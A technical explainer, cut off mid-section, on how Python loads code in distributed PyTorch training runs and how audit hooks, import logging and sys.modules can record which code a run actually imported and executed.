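# Recording which code a training run actually imported and executed

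## How code reaches a training run, and why the repository does not show what ran

A training run is one execution of a job that trains a machine-learning model. Most such jobs are Python programs, and teams usually keep their source code in a git repository, which stores files and gives each saved state (a commit) its own identifying number. The commit number is often an incomplete record of the code behind a model, although many teams note it beside the finished model and treat it as a full account. Python loads code from whatever files are on its search path when it needs them, and git plays no part in that. A researcher may have edited a file without committing it, or a configuration file may name code in another directory.

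An engineer investigating a strange result needs to know exactly which loss function the run used. Security teams have a similar need. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, that attackers published early in 2026. The release stole cloud credentials and other secrets. A team with that release on its machines would want to know which of its jobs had loaded it, and could not find out from a list of commit numbers.

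### How Python finds and runs a module

When someone runs `python train.py`, the interpreter, the program that executes Python code, first builds a list of directories to search for imports, called `sys.path`. According to Python's *The initialization of the sys.path module search path*, the directory that contains the script comes first, followed by any directories in the environment variable `PYTHONPATH`, the standard library, and the `site-packages` directories, which hold installed packages. Python imports the first match it finds, so a local file can replace a library module of the same name. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that added runtime auditing to Python, mentions developers who name a script `random.py`, try to import the standard library's `random`, and get their own file instead.

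The interpreter then compiles `train.py` and executes it from the top. When it reaches a line such as `import losses`, it goes through the steps that Python's *The import system* lays out:

1. Python looks for the name in `sys.modules`, a table of the modules that this process has already imported. If the name is there, the import ends at once and Python reads no file.
2. If the name is missing, Python tries a series of "finders". The one that matters most here goes through `sys.path` entry by entry. It can find source files, compiled Python files and shared libraries of native code, meaning compiled machine code that Python loads and calls.
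3. For a source file, Python checks for a bytecode cache, a `.pyc` file that holds the module in compiled form. By default it compares the source file's modification time and size with the values stored in the cache. If they match, it uses the cache (which can, on occasion, be stale). Otherwise it compiles the source again.
4. Python creates a module object, enters it in `sys.modules`, and executes the module's body, which is every statement at the top level of the file.

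Executing a `def` statement in the body creates a function but does not run it, so a file of fifty functions can go through all four steps without any of the functions running.

Reading the source does not always reveal what a program will import. The function `importlib.import_module` takes the module's name as a string, which can come from a configuration file, so a program can import a module that no import statement names. A program can also change a module after loading it by assigning a new function to an existing name. This is called monkey patching, and it leaves the file on disk unchanged. A log of import statements alone would omit the main script, `train.py`, because Python sets it up directly when the interpreter starts instead of importing it in the ordinary way.

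### One run, many interpreters

The description so far covers one process, but a large run has many. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, includes a launcher that starts a set of processes on each machine, with one GPU per process, according to PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)*. Each process is called a rank and has its own interpreter, `sys.path` and `sys.modules`. If two machines hold different versions of a package, their ranks will import different code.

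A run may also read its code more than once. When a rank fails, torchrun stops all the ranks and restarts them, up to a set number of times. It does the same when a machine joins or leaves an elastic job. The new processes load the current versions of `train.py` and its imports from disk. If a run starts on Monday morning, someone edits the code that afternoon, and a machine fails on Tuesday, the restarted processes can pick up the edit. According to PyTorch, rank numbers are also not stable across restarts, so "rank 3" in a log may refer to processes on different machines before and after a failure.

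A rank usually has helper processes. PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025) describes the DataLoader, the class that feeds training examples to the model. If its `num_workers` option is above zero, the DataLoader starts that many extra processes at the start of each pass through the data. These workers, not the rank, then run the code that reads examples, transforms them and assembles them into batches.

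Which version of the code a worker has depends on how it starts. Python's *multiprocessing* defines three methods:

- With `fork`, the worker begins as a copy of the rank, including every module in the rank's memory and any monkey patches.
- With `spawn`, the worker is a fresh interpreter that runs the main script again. The rank sends it functions only as references, a module and a name, so the worker has to import the code from disk for itself.
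- With `forkserver`, a separate server process starts first and each worker is a copy of that server. It does not inherit what the rank has changed in its own memory.

Python's default multiprocessing start method on Linux was `fork` until Python 3.14, which changed it to `forkserver`. The change affected PyTorch's DataLoader tests, and according to the developers' note *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*, they fixed this by manually setting the method back to `fork`. The same training script can therefore give its workers different code under different Python versions.

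PyTorch users have accidentally crashed running jobs by changing the code on disk. In the forum thread *Training fails mid-run when code is changed for distributed training*, a user renamed a file of data transformations while several models were partway through days of training. Each run finished its current pass through the data, then crashed with a missing-module error. Other users traced the crash to the DataLoader, which by default shuts down its workers after each pass and starts new ones that read the code again. In *Can pytorch load code from disk after running for a while?*, a syntax error introduced after launch crashed a running job. In *DDP is affected by code modification*, a user switched the repository to another git branch to start a second run, and the first run crashed with an error that existed only in the new branch.

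All of these people noticed because something crashed. An edit that is valid Python raises no error, so the new workers would load it. The model would then train on data prepared differently in the first and second passes, under a single commit number.

### An example run

Consider an invented run that fine-tunes a language model on two machines with eight GPUs each. It has 16 ranks, and each rank has four data-loading workers, which makes 80 interpreters at any one time. `train.py` selects the `spawn` method. If the run makes three passes through the data with fresh workers for each, it will have used 192 worker processes by the end, besides the ranks. Six pieces of code matter:

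| | Code | How it enters the run | What the recorded commit contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `train.py`, committed | The launch command names it | The exact text |
| B | `losses.py`, tracked by git, with edits that nobody has committed | `train.py` imports it | An older text |
| C | `sampler.py`, an untracked file, which nobody ever added to git | `train.py` imports it | Nothing |
| D | `schedule_v2.py`, a plugin in the shared directory `/shared/plugins` | A configuration file names it, and `train.py` passes the name to `importlib.import_module` | At most the plugin's name |
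| E | `tokenpack`, an installed package | `train.py` imports it, and Python loads it from its bytecode cache | At most a version number |
| F | `clip_gradients`, a function in the committed file `stepping.py` | `train.py` imports `stepping.py`, and the plugin then assigns a different function to the name | The original function |

Anyone who later downloads the commit and runs it will get an error at `import sampler`, which shows that the commit is missing code. The commit also contains an older version of `losses.py`, which runs without an error but computes a different loss from the one used in training.

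Python finds the plugin because `PYTHONPATH` includes `/shared/plugins`. Anyone with write access to that directory can change what the next run does, with no trace in the repository. The plugin's replacement of `clip_gradients` takes effect because `train.py` calls the function as `stepping.clip_gradients`, and Python looks up that name at each call. If `train.py` had begun with `from stepping import clip_gradients`, it would have kept a reference to the original function and continued to call it after the plugin's assignment.

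The ranks and the workers also load different code. Each worker runs the top level of `train.py` again, so it imports `losses.py`, `sampler.py`, `stepping.py` and `tokenpack`. But `train.py` loads the plugin inside its main function, which by convention only the original process runs, so the workers don't have the plugin and still have the original `clip_gradients`. A record taken from a worker would miss both D and the replacement in F.

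### Available, imported, executed, influential

"Which code did the run use?" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Code is *available* if the interpreter could have loaded it. A list of installed packages shows only that code was available, and the list can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects used to build AI systems and counted the projects' direct and indirect dependencies. They found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code in several programming languages. A single training run probably uses only a fraction of that code.

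Code is *imported* if some process in the run loaded the module and ran its body. It is *executed* if the lines in question ran. The workers in the example import `losses.py` but never compute a loss, and every process imports the original `clip_gradients` without executing it. Code can also be executed without being imported, such as `train.py` or a string of program text that a script builds and passes to Python's `exec`.

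Code is *influential* if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have come out differently without it. A line that prints progress may run many times without affecting the weights, but if it also draws a number from the random generator that shuffles the data, it changes the order of the examples and therefore the weights. A log of events cannot directly show that code was influential, because that depends on what would have happened without the code. A reviewer has to argue for it from the code, for example by showing that the loss function's output determines every update to the weights. Some influential code never runs in the training job. Cesarano and Monperrus note that changing a routing rule in the software that collects data can alter a training set while the training code stays the same.

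### Why nobody can work it out later

When the build record for ordinary compiled software is missing, an investigator can often still identify the source code. A well-designed build produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same source and tools. The investigator can therefore rebuild the program from a suspected version of the source and compare the two files' hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the bytes change. If the hashes match, the original program was built from that version.

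Cesarano and Monperrus argue that running the same training procedure twice on the same machines produces different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, depending on how it schedules its work, and the framework may choose different routines for the same operation. These small differences compound over millions of training steps. The hash of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, therefore identifies the file but not how it was produced. They conclude that the only authoritative account of how the weights were produced is the record made during training.

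Suppose that a month later the team in the example has two candidate versions of `losses.py`, one from a laptop and one from a backup. Training again with each would produce two new sets of weights, and neither would match the original, so comparing their hashes could not identify the right file, though a repeat might still expose a large discrepancy. This argument is strongest for large runs. With a small model, one machine and settings that force deterministic arithmetic, a team can sometimes reproduce a run exactly. Even then it needs the right code, and an uncommitted edit may have been overwritten by the next one within the hour.

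The record is irreplaceable, but it can still be false. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that an attacker who controls the training environment can produce valid-looking provenance for a poisoned run.

### Blocking code beforehand or reviewing it afterwards

A team can control what its runs execute through preventive controls or after-the-fact review. A preventive control stops unapproved code from running. For example, a launcher might refuse any job whose working tree, the repository's files as they lie on disk, differs from a commit that a colleague has approved. After-the-fact review lets the job start and records what it used, so that somebody can judge the record during or after the run. Researchers tend to press for review because many of them edit code dozens of times a day, mostly for experiments that go nowhere, and waiting for approval could take longer than the experiment.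 In the forum thread *Spawning DDP processes with multiprocessing randomly reads files from disk*, a user wanted to keep working in the codebase while a model trained from it, and was annoyed to find that one badly timed save could crash the run. Dower favours detection over early prevention for a different reason, arguing that intruders who are blocked early will generally switch to a method that is harder to detect. Something similar may hold for a colleague in a hurry. A launcher that checks only the repository would stop `losses.py` and `sampler.py`, but whoever wrote them could avoid the check by moving both files to the shared plugin directory. The drawback of review is that by the time anyone reads the record, the job has already used at least some of its computing time, and the code may already have done damage on the cluster.

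## Audit hooks: how Python reports imports, compilation and execution

Reviewing a training run afterwards requires a record made while it was running, and Python can produce much of that record. Since version 3.8, released in 2019, Python has raised audit events, which are named messages about operations such as importing a module, compiling source code or opening a file. An audit hook is a function that receives these messages and can log them or stop the operation.

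Dower proposed the mechanism because monitoring tools outside a Python process often lack context. In his example, a network monitor shows that something has started listening on port 5678, but may not show which process did it or what the program was doing. Training jobs have the same problem. A file server's log might show that a machine read `losses.py`, but not whether the reader was a rank or somebody's text editor.

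### How an event reaches a hook

When a rank reaches the line `import sampler`, the following happens:

1. Before looking for the file, Python's import code raises an event. It calls an internal function with the event's name, `import`, and a fixed set of arguments, including the module's name.
2. If nobody has installed a hook, that call returns almost immediately and the import continues.
3. Otherwise, Python calls each hook in turn with the name and the arguments. Hooks added from C, the language of the standard interpreter CPython, come before hooks added from Python.
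4. If every hook returns normally, the import goes ahead. If a hook raises an exception, Python skips the remaining hooks and abandons the import.

Python waits for each hook to finish, so a hook could block the import of any module not on an approved list by raising an exception. In their talk *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython*, Dower and Heimes (2019) advised against making this the normal response. They listed four things a hook can do with an event (nothing, log it, abort the operation, or abort the whole process) and recommended logging.

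No public function removes or replaces a hook. A program could use such a function to turn off the logging, do something unlogged, and turn the logging back on. Programs also have no direct way to check whether a hook is present. Dower considered adding a flag for this but rejected it because he knew of no legitimate reason for a program to behave differently when someone is auditing it. Python discards its hooks when it shuts down, and raises an event at that point so that an unexpected removal would show up in the log.

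One of the two ways to install a hook is to call `sys.addaudithook` from Python, which takes one line. The hook receives only events raised after that call in the interpreter that added it. Heimes points out that most people don't notice the restriction to one interpreter, because a process typically has just one.

The alternative is to call the C function `PySys_AddAuditHook` before the interpreter starts. A native hook like this covers every interpreter in the process and receives start-up events, before any Python code can interfere. Dower and Heimes describe native hooks as faster and harder to bypass, but such hooks are more complex to write and require a custom Python executable.

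On Linux, an administrator can also watch events from outside the process. Dower and Heimes used a short script for SystemTap, a tracing tool, to print the name of each event. When they ran it on a Python program containing only `pass`, which does nothing, the output still ended with `cpython.run_command`, `compile` and `exec`.

### The events that matter for a training run

Python's *Audit events table* lists well over a hundred events for version 3.14, many of them about networking or the Windows registry. These nine are the most useful for working out what code a run used:

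| Event | Arguments | When Python raises it |
|---|---|---|
| `import` | module name, file name, and three lists that control the search for modules | A program asks for a module that is not yet loaded |
| `compile` | source, file name | Python turns source code into a code object, the compiled form that the interpreter executes |
| `exec` | code object | Python runs a code object explicitly, as it does with the body of a module |
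| `marshal.loads` | bytes | Python decodes compiled code, for example from a bytecode cache |
| `open` | path, mode, flags | A program is about to open a file |
| `pickle.find_class` | module, name | Python looks up a class or function while loading a pickle, its format for saved objects |
| `ctypes.dlopen` | library name | A program loads a native library through the `ctypes` module |
| `subprocess.Popen` | executable, arguments, working directory, environment | A program starts another program |
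| `sys.remote_exec` | process number | A program asks another running Python process to execute a script |

The `exec` event is probably the most valuable of these. It passes the hook a code object, which includes the name of the file it came from, so the hook can connect a module's body with a path. The `compile` event is also useful because, for an imported module, its first argument is the source text, which a hook could save or hash.

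`sys.remote_exec` lets someone add code to a rank that has been training for days. The requesting process raises a `sys.remote_exec` event, and the receiving process raises `cpython.remote_debugger_script`, which carries the script's path. The documentation lists only the process ID as an argument to the first event, but CPython's tests check for the script's path too. If the requesting process has no hook, the rank's own log still contains the second event.

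### A hook that writes one line per event

The following module is enough to produce a usable log on Linux:

```python
# runlog.py
import os, sys, time, types

def brief(value):
    if isinstance(value, types.CodeType):
        return f"{value.co_name} in {value.co_filename!r}"
    if value is None or isinstance(value, (str, int)):
        return repr(value)[:200]
    return type(value).__name__

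def install():
    folder = os.environ.get("RUN_LOG_DIR")
    if folder is None:
        return
    name = f"{os.uname().nodename}-{os.getpid()}.log"
    log = os.open(os.path.join(folder, name),
                  os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_APPEND, 0o600)

    def hook(event, args):
        fields = [f"{time.time():.3f}", str(os.getpid()), event,
                  *map(brief, args)]
        line = "\t".join(fields) + "\n"
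        os.write(log, line.encode("utf-8", "backslashreplace"))

    sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

The module opens the log file before it adds the hook. If the hook opened the file itself, it would raise an `open` event, which would call the hook again, and so on. The `brief` function prints code objects, short strings and numbers, and replaces everything else with the name of its type. This keeps the lines short and keeps a new program's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, out of the log.

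If the disk fills up, `os.write` as used here would raise an exception, Python would abandon the operation it was reporting, and the training run would probably crash. Catching the exception would let the run continue but leave events missing from the log. That is probably the better choice for everyday experiments, as long as the hook counts the failed writes. A team that intends to use the log as evidence may prefer the crash.

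### Installing the hook in every rank and worker

Each process needs its own hook, and the start method determines whether a worker inherits one. A worker started with `fork` inherits the rank's hook and keeps writing to the rank's log file, so the hook writes the current process number on every line. A worker started with `spawn` inherits no hook, and one started with `forkserver` inherits a hook only if the server process had one before it forked the worker.

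The simplest approach is to call `runlog.install()` at the top of `train.py`. In the example run, this installs the hook in the workers as well as the ranks, because each spawned worker executes the top level of `train.py` again. If someone moves the call into the main function, the workers stop logging without raising an error. The hook also misses events from before the call, including those for `train.py` itself.

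Installing the hook when Python starts is more reliable. Python reads configuration files in `site-packages` during start-up, and for many years a file ending in `.pth` could contain a line of code to run. According to the release notes for Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026, files ending in `.start` are replacing that feature. A `.start` file names a function that Python calls at every start-up unless this processing is turned off. A team on version 3.15 would put `runlog:install` in `runlog.start`, and a team on an older version would put `import runlog; runlog.install()` in `runlog.pth`. A team can ship both files, because version 3.15 ignores the code in a `.pth` file that has a matching `.start` file.

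Both machines in the example need these files, and their launcher has to set `RUN_LOG_DIR`. The hook will not log anything other start-up files do before `runlog.start` runs, a gap that only a native hook avoids.

If nothing fails and restarts, the example run should produce at least 208 log files, from 16 ranks and 192 workers, plus a few from the launcher and helper processes. Somebody should count them, because the only sign of a process without a hook is a missing file. Python's `multiprocessing` module starts spawned workers through an internal function that, since version 3.14, raises the event `_posixsubprocess.fork_exec`. A reviewer can compare the number of those events in a rank's log with the number of worker logs. In older versions the function raised no event, and the `subprocess.Popen` event does not cover spawned workers.

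Matching log files to ranks takes a little more work, because process IDs no longer identify the workers once the run is over, and ranks can change after a restart. PyTorch's launcher puts the rank and restart count in environment variables, which the workers inherit. Writing both values at the top of each log file would solve most of the problem.

### Following the example run through the log

On Python 3.14, part of the log from one rank would look roughly like this, leaving out the times, the process numbers and some arguments:

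```
import         'losses'  None
open           '/work/__pycache__/losses.cpython-314.pyc'
open           '/work/losses.py'
compile        bytes  '/work/losses.py'
exec           <module> in '/work/losses.py'
import         'tokenpack'  None
open           '/env/tokenpack/__pycache__/__init__.cpython-314.pyc'
marshal.loads  bytes
exec           <module> in '/env/tokenpack/__init__.py'
open           '/shared/plugins/__pycache__/schedule_v2.cpython-314.pyc'
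open           '/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py'
compile        bytes  '/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py'
exec           <module> in '/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py'
```

The `None` after each module name is the `import` event's file name, which is missing because Python raises the event before it searches for the file. For the same reason, an `import` event doesn't prove that Python loaded anything. Many packages try to import an optional library and continue without it if the import fails, and each failed attempt leaves an `import` line with no matching `exec` line.

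In May 2024, Dower, under the username zooba, proposed an `import/module` event that would report the result of an import (*New GitHub issue #119402 from zooba*, 2024). The draft change, *gh-119402*, would raise the event after Python first loads and initialises a module, or after loading fails. The list of events for version 3.14 does not include it, so for now a reviewer has to look for the `exec` event instead.

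**The edited loss function (B).** Python found the bytecode cache for `losses.py` missing or out of date and compiled the source. The log contains the file's path but not its text, so a reviewer could tell that the rank loaded `losses.py` from the repository's directory, which the recorded commit would also have suggested, but not that the file had uncommitted edits. To record those edits, the hook would have to keep the source text from the `compile` event or a hash of it.

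The log can, however, reveal a change in the middle of a run. The first process to compile `losses.py` normally writes a cache, which later processes load. If workers loaded the cached version during the first pass through the data and a worker compiled the file again at the start of the second, someone probably modified the file in between. The cache may also have gone missing, or a git command may have updated the file's modification time without changing its text, so the second compilation is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an edit.

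**The untracked file (C).** `sampler.py` leaves the same kind of lines as `losses.py`, but in this case the path is enough to detect the problem. A reviewer who compares the logged paths with the files in the commit will find that `sampler.py` is not in the commit.

Python loaded the installed package `tokenpack` (E) from its cache, so the log has a `marshal.loads` event and no `compile` event. The `exec` line still names the source file because Python labels cached code with its source path, so the line does not show that Python read that file during the run.

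If `tokenpack` contains a native extension, importing it raises two `import` events. As *gh-119402* explains, the file name is always empty in one and always present in the other, so a reviewer can tell them apart. After that, native code raises no events unless its developers added them or it calls back into Python, and it can load other libraries through the operating system without any event from Python. Most of the arithmetic in a training run happens in native code, so the log can show which PyTorch extension a rank loaded but contains very little about the computations inside it.

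**The main script (A).** Python does not import `train.py` in the ordinary way, so it raises no `import` event for it. A hook installed at start-up receives `cpython.run_file` with the script's name, followed by `compile` and `exec`. In the workers, `multiprocessing` compiles and executes the script again, which also raises `compile` and `exec` events. The rank sends functions to these workers as a module and a name, so the workers also raise `pickle.find_class` events, which can show which function a worker received for assembling batches.

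**The replaced function (F).** The plugin's assignment to `stepping.clip_gradients` leaves no trace in the log. Dower intended Python's event for attribute changes, `object.__setattr__`, to detect monkey patching, but according to his proposal it covers only changes to types (Python's classes), to an object's `__class__`, and to a few special properties of functions. A module is neither a type nor a function, so replacing a function in one raises no event. The log does show that the rank executed `schedule_v2.py`, which contains the assignment.

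A team can close this gap in its own code, because any Python program can raise events with `sys.audit` and the same hooks will receive them. If the team requires plugins to replace functions through a helper, the helper could raise an event such as `trainer.replace_function` with the names of the old and new functions. This works only if plugin authors use the helper.

Python raises no `import` event for a module that is already loaded, so if both `train.py` and `stepping.py` import `losses`, only one `import` line appears in the log. An ordinary function call raises no `exec` event. The workers' logs contain an `exec` line for `losses.py` because importing the module runs its body, even though no worker computes a loss. For most functions, then, one can tell from an audit log that the code was imported but not whether it was executed.

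### Why older logs can miss the plugin's import

The log excerpt has no `import` line for `schedule_v2` because `train.py` loads the plugin with `importlib.import_module`, which until recently did not raise the `import` event. The shared directory is not the cause.

*gh-138310*, a change by Lisa Roach that CPython adopted on 19 September 2025, fixed this. Previously, Python raised the event in the C code behind the `import` statement, which `import_module` bypassed. The change moves the event into code that both use. Its tests load the same modules through `import_module`, the built-in function `__import__` and the `import` statement, and check that all three produce the same set of events. The order of the events can differ. When a program uses `import_module` to load a module inside a package, the module's `import` event comes before the package's, although Python has to load the package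 first. The `exec` events are therefore a better guide to the order in which code ran.

Python 3.15 is the first release with the fix. CPython's developers adopted the change after splitting off the 3.14 branch, so 3.14 would have needed a separate backport. The *Commit graph* for that branch's C import code, which runs to June 2026, contains no backport, nor does the *Commit graph* for `importlib`, which runs to December 2025. Older versions are unlikely to have received the fix. Python 3.15 has been out for less than two months, so many training clusters are probably still running versions with the gap.

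The gap affected imports that no import statement names, which are the ones for which a log is most useful. If a team on version 3.14 had kept only the `import` events, its log would have contained `losses`, `sampler`, `stepping` and `tokenpack`, but omitted the one module that came from a directory anyone could write to. Any modules that the plugin imported with ordinary statements would have appeared, with nothing to explain why the rank had loaded them.

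A team that had kept the `open`, `compile` and `exec` events would already have had the plugin's path. These events remain necessary on version 3.15 because some plugin systems load a file directly by its path, using lower-level parts of `importlib` that bypass the code Roach changed. Loading a plugin this way raises an `exec` event but no `import` event for the plugin. Version 3.15 also allows a program to delay an import until it first uses the module, and a post in *Concerns about `-X lazy_imports=none`* suggests that the `import` event should cover these imports too.

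### What to log and how to read it

*PEP 551* (Dower, 2017) gives the fullest official guidance on using audit events. Dower later withdrew it, and it now advises readers to consult their own security experts, but its reasoning is still useful. It calls preventing malicious use valuable, detecting it important, and detecting attempts to avoid detection critical. This ranking assumes, as security professionals commonly do, that some attacks will succeed and that defenders will often learn of them only afterwards.

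Most surprises in a training run come from colleagues, not attackers, so a team might reasonably rank these goals differently. A wasted week on a large cluster is expensive even if someone later finds the cause. The guidance that carries over best is to log as many events as possible and filter them when reading, not when writing. Dower argues that people often recognise an event's value only after they have discovered a problem, when it is too late to start recording. For example, the `import` event for plugin D is missing, and a team that decided in 2024 to keep only `import` events would not have expected to lose the plugins.

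Logging everything produces a lot of text. If each process loads 2,000 modules, mostly from caches, and each module generates four lines, the 208 processes in the example would write about 1.7 million lines for imports alone. That is still small compared with a single checkpoint of a large language model. The `open` events could add far more if the training data consists of millions of small files, but those lines would also provide a list of the data files that each worker opened.

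A fuller log also contains more secrets. The `subprocess.Popen` event includes the new program's environment, `os.putenv` includes the value of the variable being set, and `urllib.Request` includes the headers of a web request, where programs often put access tokens. It seems sensible to log these events but hide the sensitive values. The log should also have stricter access controls than ordinary training output.

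Dower also recommends logging an event before trying to abort the operation, because otherwise the process may disappear without explanation. For production machines, he advises against keeping the log in a local file, as `runlog.py` does, and recommends copying events quickly to a central location.

Finally, Dower suggests comparing events that normally occur together. An import usually leads to an `import` event, a request to open the file, and a `compile` event. An attempt to avoid auditing often suppresses only some of these, so he suggests investigating a log that has `import` events but no `compile` events.

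Applied directly to a training run, this rule would raise thousands of false alarms, because every module loaded from a bytecode cache has an `import` event and no `compile` event. The rule makes more sense alongside the example launcher in PEP 551, which refuses to use cached bytecode. For an ordinary run it needs some changes:

- Every `exec` event for a module's body should come after either a `compile` event or a `marshal.loads` event.
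- An `import` event with no matching `exec` event should have an explanation, such as a missing optional library or a module in native code.
- An `exec` event whose file name is not a real path deserves a look. Many are harmless, because Python's own `dataclasses` module, among others, builds small pieces of source text and executes them.

These checks will still flag some harmless exceptions, so it helps to compare a run with earlier runs of the same kind. A team can instead get closer to Dower's original conditions by giving the run an empty cache directory and preventing Python from writing to it. Every process then has to compile nearly every module from source, which makes the `compile` events almost complete and gives the hook the source text each time. Start-up will be slower, and the repeated compilation that revealed a mid-run edit of `losses.py` will no longer stand out, though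 a team can still detect such an edit by hashing the source text.

### What the hooks cost

Python raises audit events even when no hook is attached, so they add some overhead for every user. Dower measured this overhead with the Python Performance Benchmark Suite, a standard set of test programs. With no hook attached, the vast majority of the benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than they did before the events were added. Adding the events cannot have made programs faster, so differences of this size are mostly noise, and Dower considers the overhead negligible.

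He gives no figures for Python with a hook attached, reasoning that anyone who adds one has chosen to give up some speed. Dower and Heimes say only that hooks written in C are "faster" and hooks written in Python are "slow".

How much the hook slows training should depend on what each process does. Multiplying matrices on a GPU raises no events, so the hook may barely slow a rank's main loop, but a worker that opens a separate file for every training example will call it constantly. If each call took ten microseconds, a worker that opened 1,000 files a second would spend 1% of its time in the hook. The real figure could be much higher if the log is on a slow network drive. Some very common operations also raise events, including the built-in function `id`, which programs use to tell objects apart. The only dependable way to measure the slowdown is to run a few hundred training steps with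 and without the hook on the actual cluster, and to time data loading separately.

### Why a hook is not a sandbox

Although an audit hook can abort operations, Python's documentation warns against using hooks to build a sandbox, an environment that confines untrusted code so that it cannot do damage. Dower (2022) added this warning to the entry for `sys.addaudithook` in *gh-87604*. According to it, hooks are primarily for collecting information about actions that would otherwise be hard to observe, and malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python. Hooks used for security should at a minimum be native and in place before the interpreter starts. Administrators should also remove or closely monitor modules that can modify memory arbitrarily, such as `ctypes`. A training cluster can hardly remove `ctypes`, because PyTorch imports it.

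The warning grew out of a discussion in March 2021. Heimes (2021), who had approved PEP 578 on behalf of Python's leadership, agreed that the documentation should be explicit about the purpose of hooks. He added that hooks, used correctly, can help to capture an event and analyse it afterwards, which is close to what a reviewer of a training run wants. He also cautioned that hooks may not fire very late in an interpreter's shutdown. Elsewhere in the discussion, he described `sys.addaudithook` as suitable only for testing, debugging and experimenting, and insisted that serious auditing requires a custom interpreter.

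Heimes had security monitoring in mind, and his standard seems too strict for the more common case of a researcher who forgot to commit a file. That researcher has no reason to interfere with the hook, so a few lines of Python are enough to record `sampler.py`. A compromised package like the LiteLLM release runs its malicious code in the same process as the hook, which makes a log from a Python hook much weaker evidence.

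Another CPython developer, Victor Stinner, raised a problem that applies even without an attacker. Posting as vstinner (2021), he compared audit events to whack-a-mole, because developers add events only for the operations they think of, so the list cannot be complete by design. The feature's history supports his point. The *Commit graph* for CPython's audit tests shows that the `marshal.loads` event was added in June 2021, two years after the first hooks, and that events for starting programs through an internal module were added in April 2025, five months before Roach's change. In 2026, Python's security notice for CVE-2026-2297 disclosed that one way of loading compiled files skipped the function that lets hooks inspect code as Python opens it.

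A logged event is better evidence than a missing one. If a rank's log has an `exec` line for `/shared/plugins/schedule_v2.py`, the rank almost certainly ran a file from that path, unless someone has tampered with the log. If the line is missing, the rank may not have run the file, but it's also possible that the process had no hook or that the code ran by a route for which that version of Python had no event.

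## Import logs and execution traces: what was loaded and what ran

Audit hooks require some setup, and for most functions the log shows only that a process imported the code. Python has simpler ways to list imports, most of which need only one option or line of code. It also has separate tools that record which functions and lines ran.

### Asking the interpreter to print its imports

The `-v` option, one of those in Python's *Command line and environment* (2026), makes the interpreter print a message each time it loads a module. For two of the modules in the example run, the output of a rank would look roughly like this:

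```
# code object from /work/losses.py
import 'losses' # <SourceFileLoader object>
# code object from '/env/tokenpack/__pycache__/__init__.cpython-314.pyc'
import 'tokenpack' # <SourceFileLoader object>
```

The messages list the file each module's code came from, so a reader can tell that Python compiled `losses.py` from source and loaded `tokenpack` from its bytecode cache.

The `-X importtime` option prints one line per module with its name and loading time. Inada (2017), in *bpo-31415*, added it to help developers make their programs start faster. The output has no file paths, so it can't show which of two files named `losses.py` a rank loaded. The option also prints nothing when a program imports a module already in memory. In Python 3.14, `-X importtime=2` prints such imports with the word "cached" in place of the times, as proposed on Python's forum in *-X importtrace to supplement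 -X importtime for loaded modules*.

The `-v` output includes the plugin, `schedule_v2.py`, but on Python 3.14 and earlier the `-X importtime` output does not. The `-v` messages come from a part of the import system that `importlib.import_module` also uses. Python measures import times in a C function that `import_module` bypasses, and the same bypass caused the gap in older audit logs. `-X importtime` does still list anything that the plugin imports with ordinary `import` statements.

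Adding `-v` or `-X importtime` to the launcher's own command doesn't affect the ranks, because torchrun starts a new interpreter for each one. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONVERBOSE` or `PYTHONPROFILEIMPORTTIME` to 1 turns on the same logging in every rank. The messages go to standard error with the run's other warnings, so it helps to give each rank its own output file.

### Reading `sys.modules`, and when to do it

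A program can also list its modules itself, using the table of everything it has already imported:

```python
import sys

def loaded_modules():
    return {name: getattr(module, "__file__", None)
            for name, module in sys.modules.copy().items()}
```

The function copies the table first because the table's size can change while a program is reading it, as Python's *sys* warns. The result lists each module's name and usually its path, including those of native extensions. It also includes `train.py`, which the printed import logs omit, under the name `__main__`.

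The result depends on when the program calls the function. If `train.py` calls it just after its import statements, the list contains `losses`, `sampler`, `stepping` and `tokenpack`, but not the plugin, which the main function loads later. Late imports are common in other code too. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding tests, are inside functions or methods, where they take effect only when the function runs. PyTorch loads much of its compiler only when a program first compiles something.

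A list of loaded modules made when the process exits would be the most complete, but a rank that the launcher kills may never write one. A sensible compromise is to save a list after the first training step and another with every checkpoint. Each checkpoint then has a list of the modules in memory when the rank saved it, and comparing the lists from two checkpoints shows any module that appeared between them.

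`sys.modules` lists only current entries and keeps no history. If a program reloads `losses.py` after an edit, the table still has one entry with the same path. A program can also delete entries, and a plugin system that loads files directly by path may never add entries for them.

### Wrapping the import function

Python handles an import statement by calling the built-in function `__import__`. A program can replace this function with a wrapper that logs the module's name and then calls the original. The wrapper runs even if the module is already loaded, and one of its arguments identifies the module that contains the import statement. The log could show that both `train.py` and `stepping.py` import `losses`. `importlib.import_module` doesn't call `__import__`, so logging the plugin's import requires a second wrapper.

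MLflow, a widely used platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, wraps both functions to determine which packages a saved model needs. It starts a separate process, loads the model there and, if the team has supplied an example input, runs a prediction on it. MLflow records the top-level names of the modules this process imports, finds the installed packages that provide them, and lists those packages with their versions in a requirements file.

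The requirements file lists what is needed to load and use the model, which can be quite different from what was needed to train it. In the example, the file would probably list PyTorch, and `tokenpack` if the model needs it to process text. It would omit `losses.py` and `sampler.py`, because no installed package provides them, and the plugin, because a finished model doesn't need a training schedule. This is reasonable for deployment, but a reviewer who treated the file as a record of the training run would miss most of the code in question.

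### Lazy imports

Python 3.15 introduced lazy imports, which separate the import statement from the moment when the module loads. Suppose `train.py` begins with `lazy import evaluation`, where `evaluation.py` tests the model after each pass through the data:

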